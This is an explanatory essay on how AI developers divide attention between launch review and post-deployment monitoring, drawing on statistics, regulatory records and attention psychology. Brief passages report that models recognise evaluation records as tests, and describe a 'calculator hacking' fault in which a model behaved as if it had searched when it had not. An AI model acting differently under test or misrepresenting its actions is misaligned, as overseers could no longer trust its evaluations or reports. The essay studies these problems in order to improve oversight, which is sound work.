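# Dividing attention between launching AI systems and overseeing them afterwards

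## The two phases of oversight and what they compete for

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots check them for faulty or dangerous behaviour both before release and while the public is using them. Launch review consists of the tests and approvals a system must pass before release, and it ends when the company decides whether to release the system. Sustained oversight is everything the company does after release to monitor and correct the system, for as long as anyone uses it.

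A single AI system is reviewed before launch and monitored afterwards, but a company does both at once, because its earlier models are already answering millions of people while staff prepare the next one. Both jobs draw on the same employees, computers and managers' time. The worry is crowding out, meaning that monitoring falls because effort on a launch rises. A low level of monitoring does not by itself show crowding out, since the company may never have monitored much.

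### What each phase consists of

In a launch review, researchers run the model through sets of test questions and score the answers. Red-teamers attack the system to try to get dangerous help from it. Engineers check the filters around the model, lawyers and policy staff check the terms of use, and a committee or an executive weighs the results and decides whether to launch. The developer usually also publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model.

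OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that the company's models go through. A model starts in research, where it runs in sealed-off computing environments, then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment, where outsiders get it. Each move requires a safety review. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the findings, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says that its requirements slow its releases.

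Sustained oversight is less clearly defined than a launch. It is a long series of alerts, investigations and small repairs that ends only when the company retires the system. Analysts read samples of conversations or use software to do so. Engineers on call respond when the service fails, support staff pass on complaints, and safety teams investigate misuse and close accounts. When any of them finds a fault, someone has to rewrite the model's standing instructions, retrain it, restrict a feature or bring back an older version.

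The two phases can overlap. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools (programs such as a web browser), so some monitoring begins well before public release.

### What monitoring measures

Post-deployment monitoring is the part of sustained oversight that involves collecting and examining evidence of how a system behaves in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March, defines post-deployment as the whole period after a system goes into "at least partial working operation". It defines monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and information gathering. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes broader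 indicators such as economic trends.

Their definition covers finding problems but not fixing them. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly.

The team drew six categories of monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in all. The table applies each category to an imaginary chatbot that an electricity supplier runs for its customers.

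| Category | Guiding question | What the supplier might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether the chatbot still quotes the right price after the tariffs change |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How long customers wait for a reply on the evening of a power cut |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers realise that a machine is answering, and whether they act on wrong advice about a bill |
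| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether a stranger can talk the chatbot into revealing a customer's address |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant rules? | Whether the supplier keeps chat records longer than privacy law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether, across a whole region, the chatbot steers poorer households towards dearer payment plans |

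Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. A chatbot that flatters its users, which they discuss under human factors, may also be failing at its function. The large-scale category fits poorly with their definition, which excludes societal indicators. The supplier could learn that poorer households were paying more only if it knew its customers' incomes, which chat records seldom contain.

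Launch tests also work much better for some of these categories than for others. Before release, a supplier can test price questions and break-in attempts, but it can hardly test how a year of using the chatbot will affect customers' habits.

### Why launch tests leave work for afterwards

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a company tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and sees no harm. If each conversation has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of seeing no harm in all 10,000 is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate may still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians use the rule of three as a shortcut for this calculation, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event.

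A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is far below that bound. A test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it even once (1 − 0.99999^10,000). After launch, at 100 million conversations a day, the same harm would happen about 1,000 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before launch, the company would need about 300,000 test conversations and a reliable way to recognise the harm in each.

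Gaps of this size are normal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, puts evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

Rare harms are still hard to find after release. If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a team that reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations out of 100 million each day should expect to wait about ten days to see it, by which time it will have happened about 10,000 times. Reading half as many would double both the expected wait and the number of occurrences. Real monitoring should find harms faster than random reading, since users complain and software flags suspicious exchanges. But the main advantage of monitoring over a launch test is that it continues, so a month of reading 10,000 conversations a day covers the 300,000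 that the test could not.

The calculations so far are reliable only if test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which they usually are not. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, point out that a system's performance may change in a new context or when someone connects it to another tool. They add that some uses are impossible to anticipate, such as the interaction of two AI systems. Testers also deliberately pick hard or hostile questions, which helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how common those failures will be.

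Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. For the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-5.2 classify records of GPT-5.2's work as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real traffic. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but testers can no longer assume so.

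Many tests also consist of a single question and answer, whereas a person may talk with a chatbot for an entire evening. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, and a single-exchange test can't reveal a fault that builds up over fifty exchanges.

Better forecasting could shrink these gaps, and both technical studies attempt this. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test question, even where that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so a curve fitted to a small set of questions can be extended to a much larger one. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

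Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then counts the misbehaviour. In categories where both methods gave a prediction, this simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. These figures cover behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

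However, the simulation greatly underestimated one fault, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error was attributed to differences between the simulated and the real computing environment, which engineers can partly fix. Still, OpenAI learned the size of the error only by running the same graders on real traffic after release. The method also has the rare-event problem, though on a larger scale, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

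Their evidence on long conversations is mixed. The simulation generates a single reply, and adding more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. That is some reason to think that length matters less than one might fear for the more common faults, but it is little evidence about rare faults that need a long exchange to develop.

Even a perfect forecast would describe a system at only one moment. Model drift is a change in a system's performance that occurs because its inputs, its users or the system itself have changed. The supplier's chatbot drifts if it keeps quoting last winter's prices, and it may also drift when customers learn to phrase their questions differently. In the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in the typical category varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. They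 caution that OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those periods, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

That hardly matters to the user, since each of those updates also causes drift by changing the system that the launch review approved. There is also a theoretical argument for repeated checking. NIST (2026) has announced a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics, which it presents as support for securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating.

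### Staff, computers and attention

Largely the same people can do this work before and after release. Someone who can write instructions that let a grader reliably spot deception has limited hours to divide between next month's model and the one already in use. Hiring more such people is hard. Rao and colleagues list a shortage of qualified experts among the barriers to monitoring, along with its financial cost and computing requirements.

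The two phases also compete for computing power. OpenAI's study used a reasoning model at a high effort setting as its grader and analysed about 1.3 million real conversations. While processors are grading old conversations, they are not testing a new model or serving customers.

Management attention is probably the hardest of the three to expand. A company can buy processors and, over time, train staff, but an executive who has to decide on a release this week will struggle to also study a slow rise in complaints about last year's product.

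The two phases compete only in part, because a company that plans for it can use some of the same work in both. Graders that a team builds for a launch can keep working afterwards, as they did in OpenAI's study, and what monitoring finds can improve the next round of tests. But someone still has to run the graders and read the results month after month.

When launching and monitoring compete for attention, the launch has several advantages. It has a date, so everyone notices a delay. It has an owner whose success depends on it, and it produces something that customers and investors can see. Monitoring has no comparable deadline and often no clear owner. Stein and Dunlop urged large AI companies to make a senior member of staff, with a dedicated team, accountable for risk after deployment, which suggests that such a role was not standard. Successful monitoring also produces no visible result.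 A month with no reported incidents may mean that the team caught the faults early, that there were none, or that nobody looked carefully.

Organisational drift, unlike model drift, is the gradual loosening of a company's safety practice through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the electricity supplier's staff read 500 flagged conversations a week. During a busy launch they read 400, nothing bad happens, and 400 becomes the custom. At the next launch it becomes 300. The chatbot may not have changed in that time, so retraining or correcting it, as one would for model drift, would not fix the problem. Someone has to compare what the staff do now with what they did two years ago.

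The two kinds of drift can also hide each other. If the supplier's weekly count of detected faults falls, the chatbot may have improved or fewer people may be reading, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

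## How much attention each phase gets

Researchers lack data on the staff hours and computing budgets that AI companies devote to launch review and to sustained oversight. To estimate the split, they have instead counted things outsiders can see, such as research papers, regulatory documents and reports of failures. Most of these counts suggest that the period after release gets less attention, but most are also likely to understate how common monitoring is.

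### What companies publish

The largest count, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), is of research papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database. OpenAlex holds nothing by Anthropic, so the team also copied what Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their own websites, leaving out system cards and product promotions.

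The team then picked out the papers about safety and reliability. A keyword search kept any paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, such as "privacy", "evaluation" or "trust", which roughly halved the set. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the remaining papers as not really about safety or reliability. A language model sorted the 1,178 papers left into eight categories, one per paper, based on their titles and abstracts. One category is testing and evaluation. Another is alignment (training a model to behave as people intend), which the team defined as work done before deployment. A third, "post-deployment risks and model traits", covers matters such as addictiveness and flattery in products on the market.

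Company papers cluster in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and both categories have grown quickly. Post-deployment risks remained a low priority throughout the period. Strauss and colleagues count testing mostly as pre-release work and used two AI models to check that assumption. The models classified only about 15–35% of the testing papers as dealing substantively with issues after deployment, but both left a large portion unclassified. Assigning each paper to only one category also hides some relevant work. Several papers on flattery and persuasion ended up under alignment, and the team had to list them separately.

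The study's best-known result, that only 4% of company papers address high-stakes deployment topics, comes from a different method. The team searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, for words linked to eight subjects. They counted authorship in fractions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers matched (4%), compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). Elsewhere the study gives smaller adjusted totals, 1,272 and 3,140, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

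| Subject | Some of the words that counted as a match | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing, spam | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure | audits, model cards | 7 | 15 |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, addictive, persuasion | 6 | 16 |
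| Commerce | advertisements, hiring, marketing | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 |

These words identify a paper's subject but not the phase it deals with. A paper on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) counts as a match even if the researchers ran every experiment before release. A study of a month of real chat records doesn't count unless its abstract contains one of the words, and neither "monitoring" nor "incident" is on the team's list. So the 4% figure is decent evidence that companies seldom publish on these subjects, but weak evidence about how much they monitor.

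Universities have no AI products to launch, yet their share is only about two percentage points higher than that of companies, so something other than launch pressure must keep it low. One possible reason is that outside researchers can rarely see how people use a commercial chatbot. Companies can see this, but Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies' records may reveal bias or privacy leaks that could hurt them in court.

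That is one reason why papers are a poor proxy for staff time. Another is that engineers, analysts and support staff do much of the monitoring, and they don't normally write papers about it. Anthropic has published a description of Clio, its tool for analysing conversations with its chatbot Claude while protecting users' privacy. That counts as one paper, however many years of work Anthropic puts into running the tool. The proxy may also be getting worse. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publishing declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company wants to keep results from competitors.

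Strauss and colleagues also find that company research on ethics and bias has declined while work on alignment and testing has grown, which looks like what crowding out would produce. However, they observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of the model's personality, to be dealt with before deployment. Because the study puts each paper in only one category, some bias research may now be counted as alignment. The team also attributes the companies' focus partly to concern about existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. That concern could shape a research programme even if no launch were near.

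### Records of medical AI

Medicine has better public records because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases a summary for each AI device it allows onto the market. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan.

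The number appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues. They read the summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 (9.0%) contained "a prospective study for post-market surveillance". A prospective study follows a device forward in time, so this category is narrower than a surveillance plan. For example, a manufacturer could plan to review complaints every month without running such a study. The count would also miss any study that a manufacturer ran but didn't mention in the summary.

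The FDA publishes the summary once it has authorised the device, to set out the evidence behind its decision, so the summary also can't record what the manufacturer does in later years. The 9% figure therefore measures how often the summaries mention future monitoring. The share of manufacturers that actually monitor their devices could be higher or lower.

Muralidharan and colleagues also found that 70.4% of the summaries contained a performance study from before approval, about eight times the share with a surveillance study. Some gap is to be expected in documents written to justify an approval. But the pre-approval evidence was itself thin, since 62.8% of the summaries gave no sample size. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that manufacturers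 had tested only three of 1,357 authorised devices for whether they improve patients' health. Neither phase looks thorough in these records, so they give little support to the argument that thorough launch work displaced monitoring.

More recent approvals show a similar pattern. Manufacturers can now agree with the FDA on a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out how they may modify a device's model after authorisation. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan. The study suggests that manufacturers are still unsure how to put these plans into practice.

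Records from after AI devices go on sale are also of limited use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device harms and malfunctions, for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate or vague. The reports left out the most important risks of an AI device, such as the risk that its training data doesn't resemble the patients it now serves.

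Low counts of reported harm are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.2% of AI devices had reports of adverse events after sale and that manufacturers had recalled 5.8%, less than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or the reports may miss their typical failures.

Surveys of hospitals come closer to comparing the two phases, because a hospital that adopts a model can both evaluate and monitor it. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of the hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 reported evaluating accuracy for all or most of their models, 56.9% reported checking for bias, and 58.1% reported conducting evaluation and monitoring after putting models into use. Monitoring was about 13 percentage points less common than accuracy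 checks and about as common as bias checks, a far smaller gap than the FDA documents suggest.

These answers depend on how hospitals understood the questions. One survey, described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive models they had evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias, and through monitoring after implementation. A hospital could plausibly report monitoring whether it runs a weekly statistical check or has a doctor look at some results once a year. Hospitals may also have checked accuracy after adoption, so the answers don't cleanly separate work done before adoption from work done after it.

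The hospitals' accuracy checks rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and their bias checks rose from 45% to 56.9%. The only figure for monitoring is from 2024, so it isn't possible to tell whether monitoring fell over the same year. A fall, especially in the hospitals that increased their other checks the most, would be some evidence that those checks were crowding out monitoring.

### Who notices when a system fails

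In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95% of a sample of 480 incidents. One might expect companies that monitored well to discover most failures themselves. The researchers also coded 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with the European Union's AI Act on post-market monitoring, the legal term for a provider's duty to monitor a product after sale.

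The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures and harms that held 1,365 records. The team kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, which left 1,123. They removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568, and then scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases. Because AI companies actively look for misuse, the team may have removed cases that companies were relatively likely to catch themselves.

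An automated analysis then searched the incident reports for keywords and combined the results with the database's own entries, such as how the incident came to light. For each of nine legal or voluntary provisions, it coded each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues leave comparing these codes with expert judgements to future research.

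The 95% figure reflects which incidents reach the archive more than how well companies detect faults. Suppose that 1,000 faults occur in a year and companies find 900 of them, of which only 5 become public. Outsiders find the other 100, and 95 of those become public. The archive would then contain 100 incidents, 95% of them detected by outsiders, even though companies had caught 90% of all faults. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the archive probably underrepresents incidents that companies detect and resolve internally. Nobody knows how many of these there are, so the figure can't be corrected.

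The 77.1% is the share of incidents whose public record shows no sign of monitoring, but a reporter covering a faulty hiring tool has little reason to mention how the vendor checks its software. The label "non-compliant" is also misleading, because the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, more than four years into the period the sample covers. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding does not replace a legal judgement.

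Their most hopeful result is partly circular. They coded 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through internal monitoring as at least partially compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. The coding took into account how each incident came to light, so detection by internal monitoring counted towards compliance almost by definition. They also warn that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general.

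So we can't use either headline figure to estimate how much companies monitor. The study does support the narrower point that the public learns of most AI failures from outsiders. But it can't test whether launches crowd out oversight, because it has no information on whether the organisations responsible were busy with a launch at the time.

### What practitioners report

The people who do this work can at least say what hinders it. Rao and colleagues held their three workshops for NIST in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from outside government, and the third had 157 participants from a larger consortium. These figures add up to 216, but NIST gives a total of over 250 and puts the number of outside experts at about 200. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from the organisers' notes. Two reviewers sorted the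 remarks by theme.

In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 39 as third-party evaluators, though they could choose more than one role. So much of the testimony may come from people who study or test AI systems but aren't responsible for running them. NIST also asked participants directly about barriers. Its report lists their answers without ranking them, so it is a good source of possible explanations but not evidence of which matters most.

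Competitive pressure is one reason that overseeing AI systems after launch gets less attention than launching them. Participants described a "move fast and break things" attitude among developers, even in fields where errors have serious consequences. They said companies won't build monitoring unless customers want it, because otherwise nobody has a reason to pay for the extra feature. Others complained that AI makers have few incentives to worry about harm to people or to report incidents. One participant instead blamed internal bureaucracy, because it can take months for an organisation to approve a field study or for a new employee to start work.

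Participants said monitoring is especially expensive when it needs a human reviewer or covers long tasks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. Some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. One participant warned that an organisation with too few AI experts may also choose the wrong things to monitor, leading to "blind spots and overconfidence". Such an organisation could spend a fair amount on monitoring and still miss its main problems.

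The remarks about pace come closest to the question of launches. Participants found it hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before switching it on. Human review is also hard to expand as quickly as a product gains users. In these accounts, a launch adds monitoring work faster than staff can absorb it. If a team reads 500 conversations a week and traffic doubles, the share it reads halves even if nobody leaves the team. This can be as harmful as crowding out, but the remedy would be to add monitoring staff as use grows, whereas crowding out calls for protecting their time from the next launch.

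Other barriers would remain even if money and staff were plentiful. Participants said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and they lacked reliable correct answers against which to check a system's output. Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring of a medical model as a statistical test of whether its performance has fallen from its pre-release level by more than the hospital will accept. To estimate current performance, the hospital must know the correct answers for recent patients, and these are often late, expensive or unavailable.

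Suppose *τ* is zero, the simplest case, and a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 540 cases with known answers from each period. A clinic that confirms ten diagnoses a week would take about a year to collect each set, even if its managers took monitoring very seriously.

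Privacy is a further limit, because records of use may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Developers also don't always know how others use their models. According to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose and is quoted by Rao and colleagues, a developer learns this only if the company deploying its model monitors use, or receives information about it, and passes that information on.

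### What would show crowding out

High costs, missing methods and privacy limits could each keep monitoring low even in a company with no launch planned. For example, two electricity suppliers might each review 300 flagged chatbot conversations a week. The first has never been able to afford more, while the second reviewed 500 until it moved two people to the launch of a new chatbot. Launch work crowded out monitoring only at the second, but a survey taken today would record 300 for both.

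*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that competition makes AI companies put immediate deployment ahead of careful evaluation and long-term risk assessment. This is plausible, and it fits what NIST's participants said about speed. If it is true, a company in a hurry may cut its launch review along with its monitoring, so researchers can't measure launch effort by how thorough the review is. They would need something like the number of people working towards the release date.

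To show that monitoring fell because launch effort rose, a researcher needs an organisation's launch dates and its monitoring records over time, such as how many alerts staff examined each week or how long an alert waited before someone looked at it. A comparison with a similar organisation that had no launch also helps. Suppose two suppliers each read 500 conversations a week in February. In March, one prepares a launch and its count drops to 350, while the other has no launch and drops to 480 because of holidays. The launch would then account for about 130 of the 150 conversations by which the first supplier's weekly count fell, if nothing else changed there in March.

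Even this could mislead if the first supplier had installed software that caught the same faults with less reading, so the researcher would also want to know how many known faults each team missed. If the count returns to 500 in April, once the launch is over, the launch becomes a more convincing cause. If it stays at 350, the launch may have started a period of organisational drift, or the supplier may have cut its monitoring budget in the same month for an unrelated reason.

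## How concentrating on a goal hides side effects

A team may read fewer conversations in the month of a launch because its members are thinking about the launch, without ever deciding to monitor less. Psychology experiments on individuals suggest how a launch could hide its own side effects, the consequences of a system's use that the launch goal does not measure. Working towards one goal makes others less likely to come to mind, people absorbed in a task overlook obvious things, and a specific target narrows what people correct.

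### Goal shielding

Goal shielding is the tendency of an active goal to suppress competing ones. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) report six studies of it in *Forgetting all else*. Activating a goal that people were committed to consistently made other goals come to mind less easily. The strength of the effect varied with people's commitment to the active goal, their anxiety and depression, and their desire for definite answers.

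Concentrating on one goal can keep another out of mind even when a person still holds it. For example, an engineer may sincerely believe that reading customer complaints matters but not think of them once during a launch week.

Shielding was stronger when the other goal served the same broad purpose as the focal one. This is awkward for AI companies, because launch review and monitoring are both meant to keep the product safe, and someone who has spent all day on the review may feel that safety is taken care of. However, Shah and colleagues also found weaker shielding when the other goal helped people reach the focal one. A launch team might therefore keep monitoring in mind better if it needs the results, for example to write test questions for the new model based on last month's faults.

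Researchers disagree about why shielding happens. Many theories assume that people shift mental resources from their other goals to the focal one. McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues proposed a memory-based explanation in *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008), in which recalling one thing makes related things harder to recall. If they are right, a daily launch meeting could make monitoring harder to remember even when nobody is overworked, because people recall the launch at every meeting.

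People may also become less open to stray information once they have made a decision. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) compared people in a frame of mind for weighing a choice with people in a frame of mind for planning how to carry one out. Both groups did a computer task while irrelevant words appeared on the screen. In a later memory test, the first group recognised more of the words. By analogy, staff may be more likely to notice an awkward fact about a chatbot before the company has decided to release it, and a fixed launch date means that decision is made early.

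Shielding is not a defect, even though it hides side effects. An engineer who stopped to consider every complaint would never finish anything, so a company that wants to launch systems will have to accept some shielding.

### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while paying attention to something else. In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris (*Gorillas in our midst*, 1999) showed 192 people, almost all undergraduates, a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla costume walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of the viewers failed to report her, even when asked directly.

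Some of the videos showed the teams as overlapping transparent images, which made the scene hard to follow. But when all the actors performed together in front of one camera, a third of viewers still missed the intruder.

Viewers who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes noticed her less often than viewers who kept a single count (45% versus 64%). Most of the difference came from the transparent videos. In the natural-looking ones the rates were 62% and 71%, and with 48 people in each group that gap could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that a busier launch team will miss more.

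People were also more likely to notice the gorilla when it resembled what they were watching. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the team in white. A launch team testing a chatbot for rude answers might likewise spot a threatening answer sooner than a polite one that quotes last winter's electricity price.

The basic effect replicates well. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and a colleague found that only 6 of 28 people who were given a task while watching a video reported a woman with an umbrella in it, while people who watched without a task always saw her. Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five online experiments with over 25,000 people in total. In one, people counted how often squares bounced off the edges of a box, and 57% failed to report an extra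 shape that crossed the screen for five seconds.

However, the same experiments cast doubt on whether these people are really blind to what they say they missed. In the first one, 29% of participants denied noticing a red line that flashed beside the main task. Nartker and colleagues then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. If they had seen nothing, half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6% did.

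To separate what people perceive from what they are willing to report, the team used signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of people who say "yes" when something unusual appeared, and *F* the share who say "yes" when nothing did. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is zero for someone who can't tell the two situations apart;
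- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is positive for someone who leans towards "no".

In the last experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, which gives a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45. The positive *c* means that people tended to say they had noticed nothing when they were unsure.

A company can address reluctance to report by asking specific questions. An engineer who has half-noticed something odd may report more if asked "Did any answers contain an old price?" than if asked "Any problems?" The gain may be small, though. Among people in the last experiment who denied noticing the extra shape, sensitivity to its colour was only 0.12.

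### Experts looking for one thing

Radiologists are a closer parallel for an AI company's staff than undergraduates are, because finding faults is their job. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

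The radiologists may have been right to filter out the gorilla, since it has no medical meaning. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on the subject, including some in which the unexpected object did matter to the patient. The table gives results from three of these papers.

| Who took part | Their task | What else was there | Share who missed it |
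|---|---|---|---|
| 24 radiologists | Search chest scans for nodules | A picture of a gorilla | 83% |
| 25 people without medical training | The same | The same | 100% |
| 50 radiologists | Search chest scans for nodules | A large breast mass | 66% |
| The same 50 radiologists | The same | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |
| 39 surgeons and trainees | Count instrument movements in a video of surgery | A swab at the edge of the picture | 92% |
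| 34 surgeons and trainees | Watch the same video without counting | The same swab | 53% |

Tools that direct attention may add to the problem. In one study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head, some with a display that outlined important anatomy. The outlines made their steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people who had them noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary display. The video study in the table didn't find that outlines made people notice less, possibly because its participants weren't steering anything.

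Hults and colleagues warn that most of this research doesn't clearly isolate inattentional blindness. The effect requires an object that people have no reason to expect. Radiologists know that a scan may contain incidental problems, so they probably keep some attention free for them. Anyone who has spotted one oddity will also start looking for more. Many of the groups studied were very small.

A patient suffers whether or not the missed problem was one the reviewer expected, but the remedy may differ. Airport baggage screeners look for rare items that they know may turn up, and more conscientious screeners miss fewer of them, so an employer could select for conscientiousness. Selection looks much less promising for faults that nobody expects. A meta-analysis of 74 samples, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little relation between people's cognitive abilities and whether they noticed an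 unexpected object. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with a different goal, who may need to look at things the first reviewer ignores as irrelevant.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience reduces inattentional blindness. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers overlooked a gun on the dashboard. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. An experienced launch reviewer may therefore be better at finding familiar faults but no better at finding new ones.

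Telling people exactly what to look for helps them find it. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. But the instruction can draw attention away from everything else. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons made a second video in 2010 for viewers who already knew about the gorilla, and they watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events. A company that has just had an embarrassing failure may likewise watch so intently for a repeat that it overlooks other problems.

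People can overlook hazards even when they are looking for danger in general. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing beside it. The short viewing time probably explains part of this.

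### Specific targets and the dispute over goal setting

People can also notice a fault and leave it alone because fixing it isn't part of their goal. Staw and Boettger (1990) asked students to proofread a paragraph supposedly meant for a brochure advertising their business college. It contained grammatical mistakes and glaring errors of content. Some students were given the explicit goal of correcting the grammar or the content, while others were told only to do their best. The students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error, according to *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009).

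Their account gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also doesn't establish whether students with a grammar goal overlooked the false content or saw it and assumed it was somebody else's business. Staw and Boettger themselves wrote that people learn from goals which behaviour is valued. Engineers might similarly infer from a launch checklist that anything not on it can wait.

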